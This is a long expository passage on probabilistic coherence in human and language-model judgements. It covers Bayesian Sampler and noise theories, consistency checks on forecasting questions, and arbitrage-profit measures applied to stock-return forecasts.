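If a person draws samples of the same size for every question, her average answers still respect the conjunction rule. With ten samples and β = 1, she reports an average of 0.167 for an event with an underlying probability of 0.10, and 0.15 for a conjunction with an underlying probability of 0.08. Chance will sometimes reverse the order of individual answers, but it can't explain why most people get some conjunction problems wrong.

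Zhu and colleagues therefore allow for smaller samples for conjunctions and disjunctions. A person has to check two facts about each case, so she may get through fewer cases in the same time. If she gets through five, her average report for the conjunction becomes (5 × 0.08 + 1)/7 = 0.20, which is above the 0.167 for the single event. Her underlying beliefs are still coherent, but her report for the conjunction is closer to 0.5 because the prior has more weight in a smaller sample. Costello and Watts get the same result in later work by assuming more noise for conjunctions.

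The assumption has some independent support, since people's estimates of conjunctions and disjunctions also vary more than their estimates of single events. A stronger pull towards 0.5 should raise estimates of unlikely conjunctions and lower estimates of likely disjunctions. Suppose A has an underlying probability of 0.90 and "A or B" has 0.92. With ten samples for A and five for the disjunction, the average reports are 0.833 and 0.80, so the person rates "A or B" as less likely than A. A conjunction far less likely than its parts should cause few errors, because the extra pull is too weak to close the gap.

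The theory explains the Linda problem less well. People see both options at once and could judge them from the same imagined cases, in which feminist bank tellers can never outnumber bank tellers. Yet they make more errors when choosing between the options than when estimating each probability. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people remember only a summary of the cases they imagined, and that giving a precise number may prompt them to imagine more.

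### Does the same pattern mean the same cause?

Zhu and Griffiths suggest that language models resemble the Sampler because of how they learn. One can write the probability of the next word as an average over hidden explanations of the text so far, weighted by how well each fits, which has the form of Bayesian inference. If the hidden quantity is the probability of the event, and the model reports it faithfully, its answer should look like the Sampler's. They offer this as a conjecture and concede that one of its mathematical assumptions may not strictly hold for individual tokens.

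Their data cannot distinguish the Sampler from the noise theory, because the two differ on conditional probabilities and the models were not asked for any. In Costello and Watts's noise theory, a person judges P(A given B) by taking the cases she read as B and finding the share she also read as A. Multiplying that share by her estimate of P(B) cancels the noise in the number of B cases, so the law of total probability should still hold on average. The Sampler corrects each conditional probability separately, so the law should fail when events are closely related.

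Zhu and colleagues tested this on 59 people, using two pairs of closely related events: "icy" and "frosty", which were unlikely, and "normal" and "typical", which were likely. The noise theory predicts that four sums built from conditional probabilities will average zero, while the Sampler predicts that they will be positive for the unlikely pair and negative for the likely one. Seven of the eight results differed from zero in the direction the Sampler predicts. The Sampler also best fitted the average answers of 40 people, against 18 for the noise theory. When the researchers fitted individual answers instead of averages, the Sampler's advantage depended on how many samples they assumed people draw. Researchers could put the same questions to language models.

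A much simpler process also produces the pattern. If a model answers 0.5 to everything, each surplus term adds 0.5, so the sums are 0, 0.5 and 1. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge this, and reply that neither people nor models give a constant answer. But a model could still move every answer part of the way towards 0.5, perhaps because its training rewarded caution or because it partly ignores words like "and" and "not". Any process that moves all answers the same fraction of the way towards 0.5 will produce sums that grow with the surplus, whether or not it involves samples or a prior.

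Bayesian inference alone does not make anyone incoherent. The Sampler's incoherence comes from applying the same prior to every question, as though A, "A and B" and "A and not B" were unrelated. Zhu and colleagues describe an alternative that starts from a consistent prior over all the combinations. In this version, the person adds one imaginary case for each of the four combinations of A and B. Two of these cases count towards A and one towards "A and B", so every sum in the first table averages zero. The resemblance between next-word prediction and Bayesian inference therefore does not explain why a model would treat related questions as unrelated.

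The theories are still disputed even for people. Crupi and Tentori (2016) criticised Costello and Watts's explanation of several biases, and Zhu and colleagues describe a finding from this debate that their own model can't reproduce. Someone might think that Linda, if she is a bank teller, is more likely to be right-handed than feminist, yet rate "feminist bank teller" as more likely than "right-handed bank teller". A uniform pull towards 0.5 can't explain this, because it never reverses the order of two estimates. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, which applies the Sampler to another set of human estimates, claims that the model is sufficient to produce the results, but not that it is necessary. The case for applying these theories to language models is weaker still, because nobody has shown that a language model draws anything like a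 sample of cases when it writes "0.3".

### Claims and their negations

Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, used simpler comparisons on a wider range of subjects. They had GPT-4o write 517 claims of uncertain truth, plus a negation, a more specific version and a more general version of each, and checked them by hand. They used some to choose the wording of the question and tested six models on the other 400. They tested GPT-4o on only 100 to save money. Each model answered every question five times, and the researchers averaged the answers.

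| Model | Rated the specific version lower | Rated the general version higher | Claim and negation missed 100% by over 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 59.5% | 72.5% | 94.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 45.2% | 51.5% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.7% | 77.1% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 66.0% | 74.0% | 59.0% |
| Average of all seven | 58.4% | 71.8% | 72.1% |

The first two columns overstate the incoherence. Freedman and Toni counted equal ratings as failures, reasoning that their specific versions were always strictly less likely. A model that gives 70% to both a claim and a narrower version of it may be insensitive to the difference, but it has not broken the conjunction rule. Their instructions also encouraged "moderate probabilities" when in doubt, which makes ties more likely. So GPT-4o didn't necessarily break the rule on the remaining 34% of specific versions.

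Ties don't affect the last column, which also helps test the two theories. Both predict that the probabilities of a claim and its negation will sum to 1 on average, because the prior or the noise raises one by as much as it lowers the other. Individual sums will still differ from 1 by chance, but if each answer came from ten fresh samples with β = 1, averaging five answers would leave an error above 10 points on at most about a fifth of claims. GPT-4o had errors that large on 59% of claims, so the symmetric pull that explains Zhu and Griffiths's sums is probably only part of the cause. The high rate suggests an effect specific to the questions, such as a tendency to agree with a statement however it is worded.

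Other prompts made little difference. Adding "Let's think step by step" left the average in the last column at 72.7%, and having the models generate and weigh arguments for and against each claim brought it to 71.1%. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did better than most of the smaller models, as in Zhu and Griffiths's experiment. But when they rated a more specific version of a claim as more likely than the original, or a more general version as less likely, their errors were larger.

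### GPT-5 and the 2020 election

Nobody seems to have repeated Zhu and Griffiths's full set of sums on the leading models of 2026. The closest test is in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026). They gave GPT-5, OpenAI's reasoning model from August 2025, the questions that 553 Americans had answered shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Each participant had judged 78 probabilities, such as that of Biden winning Ohio, or of Biden winning both Ohio and Missouri. They ran GPT-5 once for each participant, telling it to answer as a person of the same age, sex, education and state.

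| Measure | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the total for Trump and Biden winning a state | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average error in the total for the four possible results in two states | 1.250 | 0.001 |
| Conjunctions rated above at least one part | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of those errors in which the conjunction exceeded both parts | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| Disjunctions rated below at least one part | 57.5% | 18.7% |

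The second row bears directly on the Sampler. The four possible results cover every case, so their probabilities must total 1, but the Sampler adds a constant to each. With five samples and β = 1, it predicts an average total of 1.29. GPT-5's totals show almost no such excess. People's totals were off by more than 1, which is the error the Sampler predicts in its extreme case, when someone draws no samples and answers 0.5 all four times. Random scatter enlarges the human figure, but Imannezhad and colleagues also report that a rival theory predicted the responses of all 1,451 participants better than the Sampler did.

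Unlike the models of 2024, GPT-5 could reason before answering and could see its seven most recent questions and answers. The researchers chose this limit to imitate human memory. The six single-state questions came first, so if GPT-5 had already given Trump's chance in Ohio, it could still see that answer when asked for Biden's chance there and only had to subtract it from 100. Imannezhad and colleagues expect the size of this window to matter little, but they did not vary it.

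The window might also explain why GPT-5's totals were almost perfect even though nearly a fifth of its conjunctions broke the rule, since answers given close together could agree with one another but conflict with earlier ones. Suppose GPT-5 gives Trump a 70% chance of winning Ohio and, many questions later, gives the four possible results for Ohio and Missouri as 72%, 1%, 25% and 2%, where the 72% is for Trump winning both. These total 100%, but the 72% is higher than his 70% chance of winning Ohio.

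GPT-5's conjunction and disjunction errors correlated at 0.97 across its 553 runs, against 0.03 for people. Imannezhad and colleagues see a resemblance to an early theory borrowed from quantum mathematics, in which considering one event changes how a person judges the next. In that theory, the judged probability of a conjunction can exceed that of one of its parts but never both. They add that the correlation may be an artefact of GPT-5 making so few errors.

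A simpler explanation is that GPT-5 calculated its disjunctions with the disjunction rule. Under that rule, a conjunction that exceeds B by 3 points puts the disjunction 3 points below A. Each conjunction error would therefore produce an equal disjunction error, which would account for the nearly identical rates of 18.8% and 18.7%. The share of errors involving both parts was also the same for conjunctions and disjunctions, at 0.5%. GPT-5's individual answers would show whether it used the rule.

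Knowledge of the election result does not seem to explain the low error rates. The researchers used 100 of the participant profiles to ask about the 2028 election, with unnamed Democratic and Republican candidates. Conjunction errors fell to 12.9% and disjunction errors to 14.7%.

Other recent work also suggests that newer models resemble people less than older ones did. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, collected likelihood ratings from 25 to 30 people for each of 210 everyday inferences and compared them with answers from eight reasoning models. The models consistently failed to reproduce the spread of human answers. Although that spread mostly reflects disagreement between people, not variation in one person's answers, we can't assume that newer models show the human-like scatter Zhu and Griffiths found in four older ones.

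## Consistency checks on forecasting questions

We can't score a forecast about 2028 until the year is over, but we can test today whether it is consistent with the same forecaster's other forecasts. If a model gives a candidate a 50% chance of becoming president and gives a 70% chance that someone else will, at least one of the numbers is wrong, because they should add up to 100%.

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used consistency checks as a general method for finding mistakes in systems whose answers people can't check directly. They tested the method on chess, legal judgments and forecasts. A chess engine gave opposing evaluations to equivalent positions, and an AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to his record. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get better and then worse over time,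 although a record can only improve.

Fluri and colleagues mostly used a separate formula for each kind of mistake, so the scores were hard to compare or add up. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) replaced these formulas with a common measure, the profit an opponent could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. It also introduced a much larger test that uses this measure on the kind of question people forecast and trade on.

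### Building sets of related questions

Paleka and colleagues started with single yes/no questions. They took 242 from Metaculus and Manifold, two websites where people forecast events, and chose only questions whose answers became known between May and August 2024. Another 1,000 came from news articles of July and August 2024. Questions written from articles tend to have the answer "yes", because most events in the news did happen. To correct for this, GPT-4o wrote variants with a different company or country, such as turning a question about a Tesla software upgrade into one about Ford. Perplexity, an AI search service, then looked up what had happened, with an error rate below 5% in the researchers' tests. All the outcomes came after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them.

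GPT-4o then turned the single questions into logically related sets. For some checks it only had to write a negation or a paraphrase. Others needed two or more questions, and combining them at random would have paired unrelated topics, such as whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion by 2030, given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40%. A language model therefore rated 2,000 candidate combinations for relevance, and the researchers kept the 200 most relevant for each check. They used another prompt to reject sets whose logic did not hold. For example, "half the world's population will live in Asia by 2050" doesn't imply "Asia will have at least 3 billion residents", because the world's population might shrink.

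The ten checks cover most of the rules introduced earlier:

| Check | Questions in the set | What coherent answers must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A; not A | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | A; A in other words | The two probabilities are equal |
| Consequence | A; B, which A implies | P(A) is at most P(B) |
| And | A; B; A and B | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 |
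| Or | A; B; A or B | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) |
| And-or | A; B; A and B; A or B | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) |
| But | A; B and not A; A or B | P(A) + P(B and not A) = P(A or B) |
| Conditional | A; B given A; A and B | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |
| Double conditional | A; B given A; C given A and B; all three | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) |
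| Expected evidence | A; B; A given B; A given not B | P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B) |

The last is the law of total probability with two states, B and not B. The check sets P(not B) to 1 − P(B) instead of using a separate forecast for it.

The researchers put every question to a model separately, so its answer about A was not available to it when it judged "A and B". Each question came with a title, a date and detailed criteria for deciding the answer.

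Those criteria can make a check unreliable, because a set tests coherence only if its questions mean exactly what the check requires. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't easy to write criteria that match a combined event. Even a simple question can have a title and criteria that conflict. They give the example of a Metaculus question whose title is about SpaceX landing people on Mars "before 2030", but whose criteria accept a landing up to 31 December 2030. A model could reasonably give different answers depending on whether it followed the title or the criteria, so some failures may come from the questions rather than the model.

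### Pricing a disagreement

Guaranteed profit at fixed prices grows with the stakes, so Paleka and colleagues instead treated the model's probabilities as the opening prices of a logarithmic market maker. This is an automatic trader, proposed by the economist Robin Hanson, that always offers a price but raises it as people buy and lowers it as they sell. Someone who moves the price of a contract from p₀ to p earns:

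- log p − log p₀ if the event happens
- log(1 − p) − log(1 − p₀) if it doesn't

The logarithms are natural, and the amounts are in dollars for a market maker with a $1 subsidy. All payments scale with the subsidy. For example, moving a price from 0.50 to 0.60 earns $0.18 if the event happens and loses $0.22 if it doesn't. The price moves against the opponent as he trades, which limits how much he can guarantee himself.

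Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.5 and "not A" a probability of 0.6. The opponent has no idea whether A will happen. He chooses some number p and moves the price of A to p and the price of "not A" to 1 − p, which makes the two prices coherent. If A happens, he earns log(p/0.5) on the first contract and log(p/0.4) on the second, since the model had given "not A" a 0.4 chance of being false. If A doesn't happen, he earns log((1 − p)/0.5) and log((1 − p)/0.6). A higher p increases his total in the first case and reduces it in the second, so his worst result is best when the two totals are equal. That happens at p = 0.449:

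| Outcome | Earned on A | Earned on "not A" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A happens | −0.1065 | 0.1166 | 0.010 |
| A does not happen | 0.0962 | −0.0861 | 0.010 |

Solving the same problem for any pair of answers gives a formula for the guaranteed profit on negation:

−2 log( √[P(A) × (1 − P(not A))] + √[(1 − P(A)) × P(not A)] )

For 0.5 and 0.6, the two square roots are 0.447 and 0.548, and the profit is again about 0.01. Paleka and colleagues use 0.01 as the threshold for failure on all ten checks, so a model fails if its answers are as inconsistent as those of a forecaster who gives the two parties in an American presidential election a total probability of 110%.

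Small disagreements yield very little profit on this measure. Answers of 0.5 for A and 0.51 for "not A" give a profit of only 0.0001, so a model whose answers vary by a point or so can still pass. A gap of the same size yields more profit when a probability is close to 0 or 1. Answers of 0.89 for A and 0.01 for "not A" miss 100% by ten points and give a profit of 0.057. They put the chance of "not A" at 11% and 1%, which is a much bigger disagreement than between 50% and 60%. Most of Fluri and colleagues' measures would have treated these two disagreements alike.

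The conditional check works similarly, except that bets on "B given A" are void if A doesn't happen. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.5, B given A 0.5, and "A and B" 0.4. The first two answers imply 0.25 for "A and B", so the model has in effect given two probabilities for the same event. The profit from two such estimates, x and y, is −2 log(√(xy) + √((1 − x)(1 − y))), which is 0.026 here. For most of the other checks, the researchers find the best bets numerically. These profits cannot be compared directly with Andrews and Sarkar's, which come from a linear program and use a different unit.

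Paleka and colleagues' second measure, which they call frequentist, compares the model with an imaginary forecaster who simulates the world many times and reports how often each event occurred. Her answers are coherent on average, but chance makes her answers to separate questions disagree slightly. For negation, the measure divides the gap between P(A) + P(not A) and 1 by √[P(A)(1 − P(A)) + P(not A)(1 − P(not A)) + 0.001], where the 0.001 only prevents division by zero. A model fails if the result is above 0.129, a limit that a forecaster with 400 simulations would exceed about 1% of the time. For example, answers of 0.5 and 0.59 give 0.128 and just pass, while 0.5 and 0.6 give 0.143 and fail.

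### How often the models of 2024 failed

The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, most of them both with and without an instruction to reason in writing first. Each version answered 5,000 sets of questions, except for OpenAI's o1-preview, which answered 500 because of its cost. These are the failure rates on the arbitrage measure for o1-mini, an early reasoning model, and for GPT-4o mini, which had no built-in reasoning stage:

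| Check | o1-mini, website questions | o1-mini, news questions | GPT-4o mini, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 43% |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 27% |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% | 10% |
| And | 24% | 23% | 20% |
| Or | 48% | 48% | 13% |
| And-or | 65% | 57% | 38% |
| But | 60% | 63% | 75% |
| Conditional | 41% | 66% | 88% |
| Double conditional | 30% | 54% | 85% |
| Expected evidence | 47% | 45% | 27% |

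o1-mini failed almost as often on paraphrases as on negations, so the word "not" was probably not its main difficulty. Its answers changed whenever the wording did. They might also have changed if the wording had stayed the same, but none of the ten checks puts an identical question twice, so the results can't separate the effect of wording from random variation. Random variation alone could produce failure rates of this size. In the Bayesian Sampler theory of human judgement described earlier, someone who judged an evenly balanced question from ten imagined cases would fail the negation check about half the time.

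Even an erratic forecaster will often pass the "and" and "consequence" checks by luck, because they only require answers to stay within a range, whereas negation requires an exact total. So we can't conclude from o1-mini's low rates on those two checks that it understood their rules better.

GPT-4o mini failed less often than o1-mini on seven of the ten checks and more often on "but" and the two conditional checks. A model that answered 50% to every question would show an extreme version of this pattern, always passing the same seven checks and always failing the other three. For example, the conditional check would compare 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 with 0.5. GPT-4o mini's answers may therefore have been too close to 50%, which would fit the pull towards 0.5 that Zhu and Griffiths found in older models. GPT-4o mini failed the "but" check, one of the sums that such a pull makes positive, 75% of the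 time, and failed "and-or", the sum in which the pull cancels out, 38% of the time. This evidence is only suggestive, because failure rates don't record the direction of an error.

Paleka and colleagues also ran the long-range test that had motivated the project. They had a language model write questions about events up to 2028, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union. They kept 900 questions and used them to build 3,000 sets of related questions. They tested only GPT-4o on these sets, with written reasoning, and it failed 49% of the checks for negation, 37% for paraphrase and 65% for double conditionals.

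### Results from newer models

Nobody seems to have published results on all ten checks for the leading models of 2026. Several other tests partly overlap with these checks.

*ForecastBench* (2024) presents a benchmark with regularly updated questions, some of which combine several events. The models of 2024 did markedly worse on these combinations than on single events. With the combinations included, superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record) had a Brier score of 0.076, the general public 0.096, and the best model, GPT-4o, 0.130. These scores measure accuracy and are weak evidence of coherence. The researchers did not ask people about the combinations, but calculated those forecasts from people's forecasts for the single events, assuming that the events were independent. This ignored anything people knew about how the events were connected, but it ensured that their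 combined forecasts obeyed the conjunction rule. The models had no such guarantee because they had to forecast the combinations themselves.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested coherence directly, using the benchmark's questions from June 2026. They wrote ten scenarios for each of three rules: equivalent questions get equal probabilities, a full set of outcomes totals 100%, and a narrower event is never more probable than a broader one. For example, one question was whether a Spider-Man film would score at least 95% on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. Under the third rule, a model can't give that a higher probability than a score of at least 90%. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B, an older model with no reasoning stage.

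When each question was asked in a separate chat, a Dutch book was possible in more than half the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. These rates are not comparable with Paleka and colleagues', because any disagreement, however small, allows a Dutch book. When all the questions in a scenario were asked in a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini, and Gemma failed only one scenario in thirty.

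Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no lasting set of beliefs that carries over from one chat to the next. This fits the results in the previous section, where GPT-5 could see its most recent answers and gave almost perfect totals for them. But a model might give an event and its negation 70% and 30% in one chat and 50% and 50% in another. Each chat would be coherent, yet someone who asked about the event in the first and its negation in the second would get 70% and 50%, which add up to 120%.

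Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, ran the largest recent test. They gave GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, access to news searches and asked it 1,587 questions that the same benchmark had published between May and July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the related questions, which GPT-5.1 answered separately. The average squared gap between 100% and the sum of GPT-5.1's probabilities for an event and its negation was 0.047, equivalent to missing by 22 points each time. For sets of three or more outcomes that together cover every possibility, the average squared gap was 0.224, equivalent to missing by 47 points each time.

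The arbitrage profit on a negation is never smaller than the squared gap, so GPT-5.1's average profit must have been at least 0.047. Among the 2024 models, o1-mini averaged 0.07 on website questions and 0.08 on news questions, and GPT-4o mini averaged 0.036 on news questions. These figures are only roughly comparable because the questions differed, so they don't show that GPT-5.1 was less coherent than GPT-4o mini, but they do show that more than a year of progress had not eliminated incoherence. News searches may even have made it worse, because GPT-5.1 gathered evidence separately for each question and could have read one set of articles before judging an event and another before judging its negation.

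### Can coherence stand in for accuracy?

A test on questions about 2028 is most useful if the more coherent forecasters also turn out to be the more accurate ones. Paleka and colleagues examined this with the questions whose answers were already known. For each check, they calculated the correlation between a forecaster's average violation and its Brier score. A positive correlation means that the more coherent forecasters were also more accurate. The last column of this table shows which checks a forecaster could pass by always answering 50%:

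| Check | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions | Passed by always answering 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| Double conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |
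| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | No |

The 0.92 correlation for the conditional check is impressive, but it is the highest of twenty in the table, and they come from very few forecasters. The paper lists fifteen, counting the same model with and without written reasoning as two, and the researchers left out any that did worse than always forecasting 50%. With fourteen independent forecasters, a correlation would have to be above about 0.53 or below −0.53 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. So the −0.36 for negation doesn't show that incoherent models forecast better, but many of the positive correlations are also too weak to be significant. The forecasters were also far from independent, since several were versions of GPT-4o or Llama 3.1.

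Better models may simply be better at both forecasting and staying consistent, as Paleka and colleagues point out. They compared the forecasters' Brier scores with their error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, to see how much general ability could explain. The correlations were 0.55 for website questions and 0.38 for news questions. The combined arbitrage measure predicted accuracy only slightly better than MMLU error rates did, but the combined frequentist measure had higher correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. Brier scores also depend on how recent a model's training data is, which has little to do with coherence.

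Answers that stay close to 50% might explain why the conditional checks correlated so well with accuracy. A forecaster that hedges too much gets a poor Brier score on fairly predictable events and also fails these checks. If so, the checks are useful for detecting excessive caution but might be less informative about forecasters that are no longer too cautious. This explanation doesn't fit the "and" check, which correlated with accuracy on both sets of questions even though a forecaster that always answers 50% would pass it.

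Even if more coherent forecasters tend to be more accurate, making a forecaster more coherent may not make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's answers by arbitraging them against each other, which made them more coherent on the targeted checks but not reliably more accurate. Yuan and colleagues compared two simple ways of removing every measured violation from GPT-5.1's forecasts. Moving the forecasts to a nearby coherent set improved the Brier score by 2.8%, while having a language model reconcile them, without any special training, made it 4.0% worse. Both sets of forecasts were equally coherent, so checks of these kinds could not have shown which was more accurate.

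Training a model to be accurate may make it coherent more reliably than the reverse. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) rewarded a small model for accurate and well-calibrated forecasts of news events, but not for coherence, and report large improvements on consistency checks for long-term forecasts. This result gives some support for using the checks to compare forecasters that were not trained to pass them.

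If developers train a model on the checks, a high score could become meaningless, because probabilities can be coherent without containing any information about the world. Paleka and colleagues suggest keeping part of future benchmarks secret, or having an adversary search for the questions on which a particular model's answers are most likely to be inconsistent.

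## Guaranteed-profit bets against stock-return forecasts

Paleka and colleagues' ten checks each test one probability rule, using news questions whose wording can be ambiguous. Andrews and Sarkar asked about stock returns instead. Their events are ranges of numbers, so the relations between them are unambiguous, and a single calculation of arbitrage profit tests every probability rule on them at once.

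### Fourteen questions about one day

Andrews and Sarkar used daily stock returns from 15 August to 23 December 2025. They picked 50 trading days at random and two stocks on each, for a total of 100 stock-days and 98 companies. For each stock-day, they gave the model the stock's returns on the previous 60 trading days, with the dates but without the company's name, and asked it to forecast the next day's return.

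To put calm and volatile stocks on the same scale, the researchers divided every return by the standard deviation of those 60 returns, a measure of how much they vary. They then sorted the scaled returns into four bins: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. The four bins form 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain: each single bin, each pair and each set of three.

The researchers asked for the probability of each event in a separate session, so the model could not see its other answers. They chose this format because questions from different users also reach a model in separate sessions. In every session, they told the model that it was a probabilistic forecaster. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) recommends a fixed role like this because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

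The 15 models included Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and open models such as DeepSeek V4 Flash and Mistral Small 3.2. But 345,500 of the 365,100 queries went to GPT-OSS-120B. OpenAI released this open model on 5 August 2025, ten days before the sample began, so it can't have memorised the returns it had to forecast.

### Finding the best bets

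As in the earlier examples, the opponent can buy or sell contracts at the model's stated probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar define the arbitrage profit as:

max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the price of event i, and bᵢ is the number of contracts the opponent buys, negative for a sale. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The part in brackets is the opponent's profit in the worst outcome for a given set of bets, and the maximum is the largest such profit over all allowed bets. The limit on b restricts the opponent to one contract in total, divided among the events as he likes, so he can't increase his profit just by betting more. A linear program can find this maximum, which by de Finetti's theorem is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent.

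In one particularly incoherent case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, but their probabilities total only 0.7833. The opponent buys a third of a contract on each narrow range for 0.2611 altogether and sells a third of a contract on the wide range for 0.2722, for a profit of 0.0111. He keeps this profit whatever the return. If it falls between −1 and 1, he collects a third and pays out a third, and if it falls elsewhere, no contract pays.

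The same number measures how far the answers are from being coherent. Raising the probability of each narrow range by 0.0111 and lowering that of the wide range by 0.0111 makes the two narrow probabilities sum to the wide one. Any coherent set of probabilities differs from at least one of the three answers by at least 0.0111.

This equality always holds, and half of the proof is short. Suppose some coherent set of probabilities differs from the model's prices by at most d on every event. If those probabilities were true, the opponent would expect to gain at most d per contract, and so at most d in total. A guaranteed profit can't exceed the expected profit, so he can't guarantee more than d.

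The other half shows that he can always guarantee himself a profit equal to the distance to the nearest coherent set. The proof uses a game in which the opponent chooses bets to raise his expected profit and a rival chooses the true probabilities to lower it. The profit is linear in both choices, so by the minimax theorem it is the same whoever goes first. If the rival goes first, the opponent stakes everything on the most mispriced event, so the rival picks the coherent probabilities that make the largest mispricing as small as possible. That minimum is the distance. If the opponent goes first, he has to prepare for every outcome, so the most he can secure is his guaranteed profit, which must therefore equal the distance.

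Measuring incoherence by a sure loss is an older idea. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, divided the loss by the size of the bets and tried several definitions of size. The definition affects the result. In the example above, dividing by the number of contracts gives 0.011, while dividing by the money that changes hands would give 0.021. Andrews proposed using the linear program to evaluate language models and also to train them.

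Paleka and colleagues used a different scale, on which the opponent trades with an automatic market maker that moves its prices against him. For an event and its negation, the two scales compare as follows:

| Stated probabilities | Fixed prices, per contract traded | Market maker with a $1 subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.51 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.057 |

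If the forecasts are 0.50 and 0.60 and prices are fixed, the opponent sells half a contract on each event, receives 0.55 and pays out 0.50. His profit is proportional to the gap, so small contradictions affect Andrews and Sarkar's measure more than Paleka and colleagues' measure, which they barely change. However, like most of Fluri and colleagues' measures, Andrews and Sarkar's gives the same result for a ten-point gap near 50% as for one near certainty. It also counts only the profit from the best set of bets for the whole list of questions, whereas Paleka and colleagues add up the profits from separate checks.

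On Andrews and Sarkar's measure, extra questions can raise the profit but never lower it, because the opponent can ignore contracts he doesn't want. A profit from 14 questions therefore isn't directly comparable with one from 44.

### How the fifteen models did

GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the fifteen models, with a mean arbitrage profit of 0.0021 (95% confidence interval 0.0015 to 0.0027). The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding can't explain these profits, because the models answered to four decimal places, and rounding to that precision could produce a profit of at most 0.00005.

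Mistral Small 3.2 did worst, at 0.199. That is close to the 0.25 an opponent could take from someone who answered 50% to all 14 questions. That person's probabilities for the four bins would total 200%, so the opponent could sell them a quarter of a contract on each bin, receive 0.50 and pay out 0.25.

The newest models, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, came between these two, so all three were less coherent on average than an open model from August 2025. This may not reflect what they are capable of, because Andrews and Sarkar used each provider's default reasoning setting, and some models may have reasoned more thoroughly than others. Still, the result suggests that coherence doesn't simply improve with general ability.

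The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed reliably in arbitrage profit but only 32 in Brier score. The choice of subject probably explains much of this, since next-day stock returns are very hard to predict and even a good forecaster can't gain much. Someone who gave each bin 25%, and added these up correctly for the larger ranges, would score 0.214 on the 14 questions whatever happened, which is slightly better than the least accurate model.

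The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some of this correlation is automatic because, as Predd and colleagues proved, for any incoherent forecast there is a coherent one that always scores better. Mistral Small 3.2's answers were on average 0.199 away from the nearest coherent forecast, which adds at least 0.199² = 0.040 to the sum of its 14 squared errors, or 0.0028 to its Brier score. The gap in Brier score between the best and worst models was 0.019.

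Memorisation could also have strengthened the correlation. Several of the other models were trained on data from after the sample period, which may include some of the returns. A model that had memorised an outcome would give answers about it that were both accurate and coherent.

### A possible counting error

In the worked example, the model seems to have counted how many of the 60 past returns it was given fell in each range and used the shares as its forecasts. Its three answers, 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167, equal 24, 23 and 49 sixtieths. The counts for the two narrow ranges total 47 rather than 49, so at least one of the three counts must be wrong. If the model did forecast this way, the contradiction comes from a counting error and is little evidence of the model's opinion of the stock.

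That is an inference from a single case, but it would help explain several of the other results. Accurate counts are always coherent, because the counts for separate bins add up. They also make reasonable forecasts when returns are hard to predict, so models that counted carefully would do well on both coherence and accuracy. Counting would also produce repeatable answers, and when Andrews and Sarkar put each question to GPT-OSS-120B five times, 95% of its answers were the same every time.

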